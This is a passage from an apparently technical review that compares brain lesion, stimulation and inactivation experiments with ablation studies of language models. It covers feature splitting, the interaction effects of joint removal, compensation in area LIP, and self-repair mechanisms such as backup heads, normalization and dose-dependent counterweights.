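Bernard calls all this "degeneracy", while Mizusaki and O'Donnell call it "redundancy". They also describe "sloppiness", in which a circuit's function is much less sensitive to some of its properties than to others. Changing a sloppy property has little effect over a wide range, even if nothing else compensates. In other cases, a large change has no visible effect because a second change offsets it. In four mouse models of autism, certain neurons received weaker inhibition and, to a lesser extent, weaker excitation, but their responses to stimulation were the same size as in normal mice. In a simulation of one of these models, excitation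 was 35% of normal and inhibition was 15%. Raising inhibition to 35% made the response too small, so a treatment that raised only inhibition could do harm even though inhibition was abnormally low.

A trained language model is like one of these animals. A null steering result is evidence about that model's weights, but another model with the same scores might rely on the feature.

### Copies within a language model

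A sparse autoencoder can divide one concept among several directions, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a small autoencoder might learn one direction for music, while a larger one learns separate directions for jazz, opera and guitars. Ablating the jazz direction would have no effect on a text about opera, because the direction was not active there. Several directions can also be active on the same token and push the model toward the same output, so removing one may have little effect even on texts where it is active.

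Danilov and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 4B represents the Assistant and the characters it plays, and they allowed for the possibility that a concept is split across several features. At the tokens between the user's turn and the model's reply, they kept any feature active in at least 40% of their samples, because a stricter threshold might have excluded the pieces of a split concept. At layer 9 they found four features that could each make the Assistant interrupt a role-play or a story. One replaced the text with a list of options, and another added comments on how to play the character. A null result from ablating one of these features would not show that the model doesn't use the concept, since the other three would remain.

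They then kept only features whose steering clearly changed at least 10 of the 12 texts in two or more groups of tests. This is a sensible way to find features with recognizable effects, but it could exclude a feature that has a large effect only in combination with others.

The same information can also be present at several token positions. Danilov and colleagues examined five tokens between the turns, as well as "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply, partly because models are known to store information at certain tokens for later use. When a feature was active at more than one position, they recorded its strongest activation. An experimenter who ablated the feature only at that strongest position would leave the other copies for later attention heads to read. Danilov and colleagues avoided this problem by steering at every position.

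When several units in one layer carry the same signal, researchers can ablate the direction they share instead of a single unit. Suppose four neurons each add 0.5 along a direction v, and a later layer responds whenever the total exceeds 1. Deleting one neuron lowers the total from 2 to 1.5, so the later layer still responds. Projecting v out of the earlier layer's output lowers the total to 0, however many neurons contributed.

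Oskin uses this to explain why deleting the function-word unit had almost no effect, even though removing the matching direction did far more damage than removing a random one. The damage was also 1.6 times as large at function words, where this feature should matter most. Removing the direction of a second unit, which detected sentence boundaries, did 228 times as much damage as removing a random direction. These multiples do not give the damage in nats, so they cannot be compared directly with the effect of deleting a unit. Projecting out a direction also removes anything else the layer writes along it. Even so, the results are good evidence that the single-unit nulls came from testing too few carriers.

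Ablating a direction in one layer does not remove copies of the same information stored along other directions, at other tokens or in later layers. To test for these copies, researchers have to ablate several possible locations together.

### The arithmetic of joint removal

Let d(a) be the damage from removing a, d(b) the damage from removing b, and d(ab) the damage from removing both. Their interaction is

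I = d(ab) − d(a) − d(b) = [d(ab) − d(a)] − d(b)

The part in square brackets is the damage from removing b after a has already gone. If I is positive, b matters more without a, as a backup would. If I is negative, b matters less without a, which is what happens when the two work along a shared path. The table shows some simple cases, with 1 standing for complete loss of the behavior:

| Arrangement | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Interaction |
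|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do the whole job | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| b is normally idle but makes up 70% of the loss of a | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Each does half the job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| a passes a signal to b, which produces the behavior | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The behavior needs both a and b at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The sign of the interaction can also depend on the measure. Suppose that a model chooses between two answers, and that components a and b each add 3 logits to the right answer's lead, whether or not the other is present. If the lead starts at 6, the probability of the right answer is 99.8%. Removing one component lowers it to 95.3%, and removing both lowers it to 50%, so the joint effect is 5.5 times the sum of the single effects. If the lead starts at 0, the probability falls from 50% to 4.7% and then to 0.2%, so the joint effect is 0.55 times the sum. The first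 result looks like backup and the second like a shared path, although the components' effects on the logits are independent in both cases.

This affects how to read another of Oskin's results. Removing the logic units from every layer of the 12-layer model raised its loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5 nats. The first layer accounted for 2.23 of those 3.5 nats, and the other eleven layers for about 1.27. With the first layer's units already gone, removing the rest therefore raised the loss by 2.93 nats, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. Oskin describes this as a redundant pathway spread across the layers.

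Backup is a plausible explanation, but loss in nats has the same problem as probability. In the example where the lead starts at 6 logits, the joint increase in loss is about 7.5 times the sum of the single increases, even though there is no backup. Removing an equal number of random ordinary units from each layer also raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint damage may not be specific to the logic units. Comparing that control's joint effect with the sum of its single-layer effects would show whether the logic units back each other up more than ordinary units do.

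### When "redundancy" means a shared path

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses "redundancy" to mean that features have a smaller joint effect than the sum of their individual effects. The study examines Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million individual cells. Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three autoencoder features, with most groups made up of features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. He set the features in each group to zero in all seven possible combinations and measured the effects on features in layer 17 across 200 cells.

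His redundancy ratio is the size of the joint effect divided by the sum of the sizes of the single effects, so a ratio below 1 means that the joint effect was smaller than the sum. The ratio averaged 0.59 for triplets from the same process, and 0.74 for pairs in an earlier study of his. Of 5,000 measured effects on layer-17 features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and only 0.14% were larger. One sentence in his results inverts the ratio, describing it as the fraction of the joint effect that the single effects would predict, but the formula in his methods section and these counts both support the definition given here.

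Kendiukhov concludes that each feature carries a redundant copy of much the same information. But removing interchangeable copies together would have a larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone, so his results fit a shared path better. Each triplet had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features may act partly through the later ones. A limit in the measure could also produce these results, because if removing one feature has already switched off a layer-17 feature, removing a second can't weaken it further.

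He also takes the near absence of superadditive effects as evidence that Geneformer has no logic gates that need several features at once. But such a gate would give a ratio of 0.5 (last row of the table), so his data are compatible with many such gates.

The fall from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets does not show that redundancy "deepens" either, because overlap between pairs is more than enough to explain it. Suppose each feature has an effect of 1 and each pair an effect of 1.5, a ratio of 0.75. Each pair then overlaps by 0.5. With no further interaction among the three features, the triplet would have an effect of 3 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and a ratio of 0.5, which is below 0.59.

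Choosing all three features from the same layer would be a better test, because none could then act through another. If the joint effect were still smaller than the sum of their separate effects, the likely explanations would be that a later component needs several of the features, or that the measure has a limit.

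## Brain areas where stimulation and inactivation disagree

Neuroscientists are most confident about a brain area's role when stimulating it and silencing it support the same conclusion. In monkeys, both kinds of experiment support a role in judging motion for the middle temporal area (MT), a small part of the visual cortex. Stimulating a parietal area that seems to use MT's signals shifted monkeys' choices, but a careful attempt to silence that area had no measurable effect on their choices.

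### Agreement in area MT

More than 90% of MT neurons respond best to motion in one direction, and neurons that prefer the same direction lie together in columns. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes lesion, recording and stimulation experiments in MT that all used the random-dot task. The monkey looks at a fixed point while a patch of dots flickers off to one side. Each dot lasts briefly before another replaces it. At 0% correlation, the new dots appear in random places, so the patch has no overall motion. At 100%, every new dot is shifted by the same distance and direction from the one it replaces, so the whole patch drifts. At 50%, half the dots drift and the rest are noise. After a second or two the dots disappear, and the monkey reports their direction by looking at one of two lights. The monkey's threshold is the correlation at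 which it is right 82% of the time.

Newsome and Paré reported in 1988 that destroying 2 to 3 square millimeters of a monkey's MT with a toxin raised its threshold for dots on the opposite side of the visual field to three to eight times the earlier level the next day. Its threshold on the same side as the damage did not change, and neither did its ability to judge the orientation of a stationary pattern, so the monkey was not simply tired or unmotivated. With daily practice, it was back to normal within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, never fully recovered, although its lasting deficit was smaller than its first-week deficit. Newsome and colleagues conclude that pathways outside MT account for some of the recovery.

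The lesions could not show what MT contributes, which might be only a steady background of activity that some other area needs to judge motion. Recordings made this less likely by showing that single MT neurons carry very precise information about direction. For 76% of 60 neurons, an ideal observer using that neuron's activity, and that of an imaginary partner with the opposite preference, would have had a threshold within a factor of two of the monkey's. But this shows only that direction can be decoded from MT.

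Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) first reported the stimulation experiments, which tested whether monkeys use the activity of MT neurons to judge which way dots are moving. On half the trials, a weak current passed through an electrode in MT while the dots moved. The current significantly changed the monkey's choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed them toward the direction that the nearby neurons preferred. In two examples, the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% or 20.1% of the dots drift in that direction. Stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimeter apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, pushed the choices in opposite directions, which a steady background drive could not do.

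Stimulating the other 32 sites had no significant effect, even though the area clearly matters for the task. Newsome and colleagues could not tell exactly which neurons the current excited, and they think it sometimes reached columns with other preferred directions. A researcher who tried only one site would have had about an even chance of a null result.

### A null result in area LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) looks even more closely tied to the decision. Each of its neurons responds when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. If one of the two answer targets is in that place, the neuron's firing behaves as a running total of the evidence would. It rises while the evidence favors that target and falls while the evidence favors the other, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger.

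Stimulation experiments also suggested that LIP is involved in decision-making. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment in which electrically stimulating neurons that represented one target made monkeys slightly more likely to choose it. The monkeys' response times also changed by about the amount expected if the current had added to the running total of evidence.

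Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested both areas in the same two monkeys. They first measured choice probability, which is how well a neuron's activity predicts the monkey's answer when the stimulus is identical on every trial. Given one trial that ended in each answer, it is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in its preferred answer, so 0.5 means that its activity doesn't predict the choice. They then silenced each area with muscimol and measured sensitivity, or how steeply the monkey's choices depended on the strength of the motion.

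| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

The monkeys therefore seemed able to do without LIP, the area whose activity best predicted their choices. The test statistic for LIP implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 2% gain in sensitivity to a 9% loss, which rules out a deficit close to the size of the one from inactivating MT, but not a small one. Katz and colleagues also found no significant bias toward either target.

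This null result is stronger evidence of irrelevance than most. In every session, recordings from electrodes beside the needle confirmed that the neurons had gone silent, and the silenced region had an estimated radius of 2.5 mm. The experiment also included a positive control in which two targets flashed briefly and, after a delay, the monkey could look at the remembered location of either one for a reward. With LIP silenced on one side, the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side about 9% less often on average, and their eye movements to it were less accurate. In one session, the share of choices to that side fell from 56% to 31%.

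Katz and colleagues also looked for compensation. Performance showed no sign of recovering within or across sessions, which is consistent with there having been no deficit in the first place. In six extra sessions, they put both targets on the same side of the visual field, so that the LIP in the other hemisphere would be less able to help, and still found no clear deficit. There was also no sign that the monkeys kept up their performance by changing strategy, for example by relying more on the end of the motion. The weight they gave to each of the seven successive motion pulses did not shift toward early or late ones.

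One explanation is that LIP helps choose where to look, while other areas judge the motion. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018) supports the first part. Silencing LIP reduced two monkeys' free choices of the opposite side by 23% to 36% when they chose with their eyes, but by only 11% to 12% when they used a joystick. They could still look at a single target as accurately as before. The climbing activity in LIP could then reflect a decision made elsewhere, perhaps sent back as feedback. The 2006 stimulation result does not rule this out, because current can spread along nerve fibers in both directions and alter activity in connected areas.

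Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved LIP irrelevant, and they allowed that other areas working in parallel might make it unnecessary for this task. They also noted that they had always placed an answer target, and never the motion itself, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered.

### Deficits that fade

Jeurissen and colleagues suspected that the rest of the brain had made up for the loss. They mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, which covered an area of 6 to 10 mm by 3 to 7 mm. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, and tracked performance from the first trials.

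Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers silenced LIP neurons with muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to put an artificial receptor into LIP neurons, then silenced those neurons with a drug that activates the receptor. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the inactivated LIP less often than before the inactivation. In the motion task, the dots were on the unaffected side, so trouble seeing them cannot explain the bias.

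The bias then shrank over a few hundred trials, and in most sessions it was nearly gone by trial 500. Recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In a simple test at the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys chose between treats on the left and right, and they still strongly avoided the affected side. The recovery was therefore specific to the decision task. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also became smaller from one session to the next. The fourth showed no such trend, but its drug dose varied between sessions, which could have masked one.

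The way Jeurissen and colleagues selected sessions weakens part of the evidence for fading. To show how performance changed within a session, they pooled sessions that had a significant bias in the first 100 trials. Some of those sessions will have started with an unusually large bias by chance, so the average bias would have shrunk somewhat even without compensation. This selection effect alone is unlikely to explain why the bias shrank almost to zero, and it does not affect the evidence that the bias declined across sessions.

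LIP inactivation biased the monkeys' choices but did not consistently reduce their sensitivity to the evidence. Katz and colleagues' monkeys also avoided the side opposite the inactivated LIP when they had a free choice, and this avoidance could tip a difficult judgment even if LIP played no part in weighing the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that silencing only one hemisphere should mainly cause a bias, because the intact LIP on the other side represents the evidence for both answers. They add that stimulating one side also biases choices without changing sensitivity. Their argument makes the result compatible with LIP having a role in weighing evidence but does not establish that it has one.

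Fading alone also cannot explain Katz and colleagues' null result, because they looked for changes within sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues think the smaller injections left many relevant neurons working, making the initial effect weaker and causing it to disappear faster. They also suggest that the highly visible moving elements in Katz and colleagues' study may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. But Katz and colleagues had chosen weak motion to encourage this, and they also saw no deficit with ordinary random dots, though they ran only two such sessions.

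In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman tested the arrangement that Katz and colleagues had not. They silenced LIP and compared trials with the motion in the affected part of the visual field with trials with an answer target there. Silencing impaired decisions more when the motion was in the affected part. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) describes related work from Freedman's group in which monkeys sorted motion into categories and responded with their arms. LIP activity reflected the category even though the monkeys did not respond with eye movements. So part of the original null result may have come from testing LIP's role in choosing a target when its larger role is in evaluating what the monkey sees.

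The strongest reason to take compensation seriously comes from MT itself. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons on a random half of trials. On some trials, the monkeys could take a smaller but certain reward instead of answering, which showed how confident they were. When the light cut a cluster's activity by more than about 45%, choices shifted away from the cluster's preferred direction by as much as if 2.1% of the dots in the display had changed direction. Confidence shifted in a similar way.

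These effects weakened over tens of minutes and were largely absent when the dots and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later areas adjusted how they used the signals from MT. If an effect can disappear this quickly in MT, the area with the best evidence for a causal role, then the disappearance of an effect in LIP is weak evidence against a causal role for LIP.

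### What remains disputed

The inactivation results leave little doubt that LIP can influence choices that monkeys report with their eyes. It is less clear whether LIP adds up the evidence, evaluates the stimulus or mainly favors one side of space. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing the superior colliculus made monkeys accumulate more evidence before they committed to an answer. In earlier studies, silencing LIP had either caused a bias without this change or had no effect. The colliculus is therefore more likely than LIP to end the decision, but several other roles remain possible for LIP.

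Researchers also do not know which areas compensate. Jeurissen and colleagues list the surviving parts of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere and areas in the frontal lobe as candidates. Until someone silences these areas together with LIP, as Schiller's group did with the colliculus and the frontal eye field, researchers can only infer compensation from the way the deficit fades.

Recordings cannot show whether LIP neurons influence a decision, however many neurons are recorded. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) reports recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons in a task where monkeys signaled when they had decided before they signaled what they had decided. Unlike older tasks, this one separates the timing of a decision from its content, but a neuron can track either one without influencing it.

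Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, show why choice-related activity is such an uncertain guide. They silenced MT in two monkeys and V4, another visual area, in two others, and performance fell in both cases. Electrodes in the silenced tissue could still pick up slower voltage changes, which partly reflect signals arriving from elsewhere. Before inactivation, these voltages predicted the monkeys' choices slightly better than chance in two frequency bands:

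| Frequency band | Choice probability before | Choice probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 Hz | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| 30–70 Hz | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The faster signal depended on local firing, but the slower one persisted without it. Hou and colleagues conclude that the slower signal is not causal, but its persistence shows only that local firing does not produce it. In an intact brain, the input that carries this signal might still affect the choice by changing how local neurons fire. The study did not test LIP, but its results make it more plausible that some of LIP's choice-related activity also arrives from elsewhere. The results also show that an area can contain such a signal and still be important for the task, so finding a feedback signal in LIP would not mean that LIP is irrelevant.

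### Effects that do not show function

Brief silencing can also produce the opposite error, making an area appear to do a job it does not do. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, usually with 700 milliseconds between presses. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work from the same laboratory had shown that rats could still perform this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when Otchy and colleagues silenced a much smaller part of motor cortex with muscimol, performance collapsed. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and its skill was intact when they tested it ten days afterward.

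Stimulation was misleading in the same way as brief inactivation. Switching on motor cortex neurons with light disrupted the skill, although the light was too weak to make a resting rat move. Anyone with only these two results would have concluded that motor cortex was necessary for the skill and could control it.

To find out why, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuit is much better understood. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of the song. After Nif was destroyed on both sides, birds resumed singing two days later and sang normally. When Nif was temporarily silenced with the drug muscimol, birds began singing within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults that have lost HVC. Injecting the same amount of muscimol just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect,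 so the abnormal songs were not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC's activity immediately dropped sharply. The birds resumed singing after a little over an hour, and some of their early songs were badly distorted. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing had largely returned to its old pattern. Much of that pattern came back overnight, when the birds were not singing, so they had not relearned the song through practice. In a simulation, HVC neurons that had lost their input from Nif could restore the song by becoming easier to excite.

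Otchy and colleagues therefore call Nif's role in producing a learned song permissive. HVC needs its usual level of input to work properly, but it does not need Nif to supply the song. Ordinary lesion studies had missed the temporary disruption because birds do not sing for a day or two after surgery. The explanation is less certain for the rats because nobody had identified the circuits that store their skill.

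However, recovery from a lesion does not always mean that the area was merely permissive. Quintana and colleagues, whose mice recovered while their visual cortex stayed silent, added a stage to test whether the cortex was merely permissive. They had silenced it on a third of trials, and then throughout every session for six days. When they went back to silencing it on a third of trials, the deficit returned.

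Occasional silencing harmed the mice again after they had recovered, which should not have happened if a downstream area had permanently adjusted to the missing input. If the adjustment had instead worn off overnight, when the visual cortex was working normally, the mice should have started each day of continuous silencing badly, and they did not. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on visual cortex for this task and can switch to another route when it stays silent. Recovery may have been incomplete, since the evidence for it is partly a failure to find a significant difference in 13 mice. But the return of the deficit is a positive result, and it is hard to explain if the visual cortex only supplied background activity.

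### When to measure

These experiments give different results because they measure at different times. Performance in the first trials after an area goes silent can show what the animal normally relies on, but may also reflect disruption to downstream areas. Days later, that disruption has usually passed, and performance shows what the animal can do with the rest of its brain.

A simple made-up example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose silencing an area biases choices by 20 percentage points at first, and that the bias halves every 100 trials. Suppose also that the starting bias is 20% smaller in each new session. Using 12 sessions of 409 trials (the median length in Katz and colleagues' study, where one monkey had 12 LIP inactivations), the average bias would be:

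| Trials included | First session only | All 12 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 trials | 14.4 points | 5.6 points |
| All 409 trials | 6.6 points | 2.6 points |

An experimenter could report a bias of 14 points or one of less than 3 from the same experiment, depending only on which trials they average. Plotting the effect against trial number and session number would show how it varies.

The early window contains few trials, which makes a bias harder to detect. If choices split about evenly, the difference in choice rates between 100 trials before inactivation and 100 after has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so one session could barely distinguish a 14-point bias from chance. Repeating the session in the same animal helps less if the animal is learning to compensate. It is better to test more animals and to choose the early window before looking at the data.

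Experimenters can also slow the compensation. To do this, Otchy and colleagues tested their muscimol-treated rats for only ten minutes at a time. Slonina and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers during inactivation may teach the animal to solve the task another way. Giving rewards at random on those trials avoids this, but an animal that notices the difference may change its strategy anyway.

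A language model can recover from an intervention while it generates a long answer, though it cannot compensate across separate runs. A score for the whole answer can therefore hide an effect on the first few sentences.

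## Self-repair in language models after ablation

A language model can partly offset an ablation within a single forward pass, because later layers respond to the altered residual stream. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant.

### Direct and total effects

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, which is the change in the output when all later components can change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines the direct effect as the change when every other component keeps its value from a normal run. Researchers can calculate the direct effect from that run, because it depends only on how much the vector the component adds to the residual stream raises or lowers the logit of interest.

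Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing the head removes this direct effect, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had not fallen at all, the self-repair would be 0.5, and the ablation would give a null result even though the head has a direct effect.

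The result can also be negative. If removing the same head lowered the logit by 0.8, later components must have depended on its output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. The formula gives only the net result, so 0.6 of repair and 0.3 of breakage would give the same value as 0.3 of repair alone.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John giving a drink to Mary. Three "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. To check whether they had missed other heads that do the same thing, the researchers ablated all three at once. The difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's, normally about 3.6, fell by only 5%.

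After ablating the name movers, Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly affected the output and called the eight strongest backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The others were more varied, and one had seemed to copy the wrong name in the intact model. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

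McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair does not require dropout during training. They took a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained without dropout, and ablated its layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

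They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's top token, and lower it less after an ablation. The two responses were strongest around the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the score less.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why the two responses differ. One component contributes x, and a later one responds to it. If the later component always cancels the first one's contribution, the output is 0 whether or not the first component is ablated. If it instead contributes nothing until the first component is ablated and then supplies x, the output is always x. Ablating the first component doesn't change the output in either case, but its contribution reaches the output only in the second.

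*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced part of GPT-2 small's self-repair to an attention head in layer 10. This head lowers the score of a token that earlier layers are predicting if the token has already appeared in the text. When researchers remove the heads that promote a token such as "Mary", the layer 10 head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the loss. This explained 39% of the self-repair on a narrow task.

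### Repair on ordinary text

These studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead removed single heads from several model families and tested them on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They used resample ablation and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

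One of them is normalization. Before a model converts the final residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so the scale falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

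If a head contributes 0.5 to an original logit of 15, and ablating it shrinks the normalization scale enough to make S/S′ equal 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalization has repaired 0.29 of the 0.5, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution. The size of this effect depends on the quantity measured. If the head had instead contributed 0.5 of a 3.6-logit lead between two names, the same change in scale would have repaired only 0.06.

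For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalization scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Across models, normalization offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide, because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. They also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's self-repair was 60% of its direct effect, for example, normalization would account for half of the self-repair.

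The other mechanism involves "erasure" neurons, which partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and its output causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the remaining 0.7x counts as repair under the formula.

A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most helpful neurons changed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons made small changes that largely canceled out, so the top few don't fully explain the repair.

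Models are not ablated in normal use, so it is puzzling that they would have backups for ablated heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. In support of this, the backup name movers started copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text, so they do more than replace ablated heads. However, induction heads did not seem to be repaired, so the idea probably does not apply to every kind of head.

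### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They argue that later components already respond to the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation only changes how much there is to respond to. To test this, they varied the strength of the intervention.

One study tested whether four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could tell true statements from false ones. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, the study found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the partner statement cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 53% to 57%.

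If an intervention sets a core neuron to the value v, its dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the average of the neuron's activations on the two partner statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being tested. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps the two. Imagine a neuron with an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

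| Intervention | New activation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean ablation (average of 4) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from a true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from a false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Only mean ablation removes the signal here. Zero ablation more than reverses it on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, so the two effects could cancel if a researcher averaged them. Mean ablation does not always work this well, because when the two activations are close together, Δ is small and the dose can be large. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as far as 5.1 from zero.

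They then measured how much a later unit contributes to the right answer at each dose. The units were mostly neurons, along with some directions in the output of attention heads and MLP layers. A unit's contribution, E, is the amount by which the right answer's lead falls when the unit gets the value it takes on the partner statement under the matching dose. For doses between +1 and −1, it roughly follows a straight line:

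E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about truth. The slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Units with a negative slope, called "counterweights", contribute more to the right answer as the core's signal weakens. Units with a positive slope, called "relays", contribute less as the signal weakens, which adds to the damage.

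Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B works strongly against the right answer in the intact model. Averaged over true and false statements, its contribution in logits at dose λ is fitted by the line E(λ) = −0.22 − 0.73λ. The line gives −0.95 in the intact model (λ = 1; measured, −1.07) and −0.22 at a dose of 0, so 0.73 logits of opposition disappear. A researcher would count that as self-repair, even though the neuron still works slightly against the answer. It supports the answer only at doses below −0.3, and at −1 it contributes +0.51 (measured, +0.54).

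Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 units that could respond to the core follow the law. Of these, 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays. They counted a unit if its slope was reliably different from zero, which shows that the unit responds to the core but not that its response is linear. For eight of the 68, a single line explained less than 20% of the variation. The fits were much better when true and false statements shared a slope but had separate values of "own", with a median of 82% to 91% of the variation explained, depending on the model.

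The researchers got a better test of the line's shape by running doses of +0.5 and −0.5 after fitting the lines. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses. This counts against a sharp switch, because a component that stays inactive until the core's signal falls below some level would have produced a flat line followed by a rise. The results do not establish that the relationship is linear, since a curve through the same three fitted doses had only about a sixth of the error.

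Normalization explains little of this change. It multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it cannot turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one. For one strong counterweight in each of three models, normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the change and often pushed in the opposite direction. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure because Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations rather than deleting them, and swapping does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. They note that the 4.5% ceiling does not carry over to deletion.

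### Release or reserve

The meaning of a small ablation effect depends on whether self-repair comes from a mechanism that was already counteracting the head or from a backup that activates only after the ablation. In the erasure example, the head adds x to the logit but also causes the loss of 0.7x, so its net contribution is 0.3x, and an ablation that lowers the logit by 0.3x measures that correctly. But if another head was inactive and supplied 0.7x only after the first was ablated, the first head was contributing all of x, and the ablation understates its contribution because of preemption.

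Much apparent self-repair seems to occur because components that were opposing the ablated component stop doing so once it is gone. Copy suppression works this way, and Ahmad and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They varied the strength of the intervention on two of the name mover heads and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven offset changes in the name movers' output. Five of these were backup name movers. McDougall and colleagues' suppression head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest.

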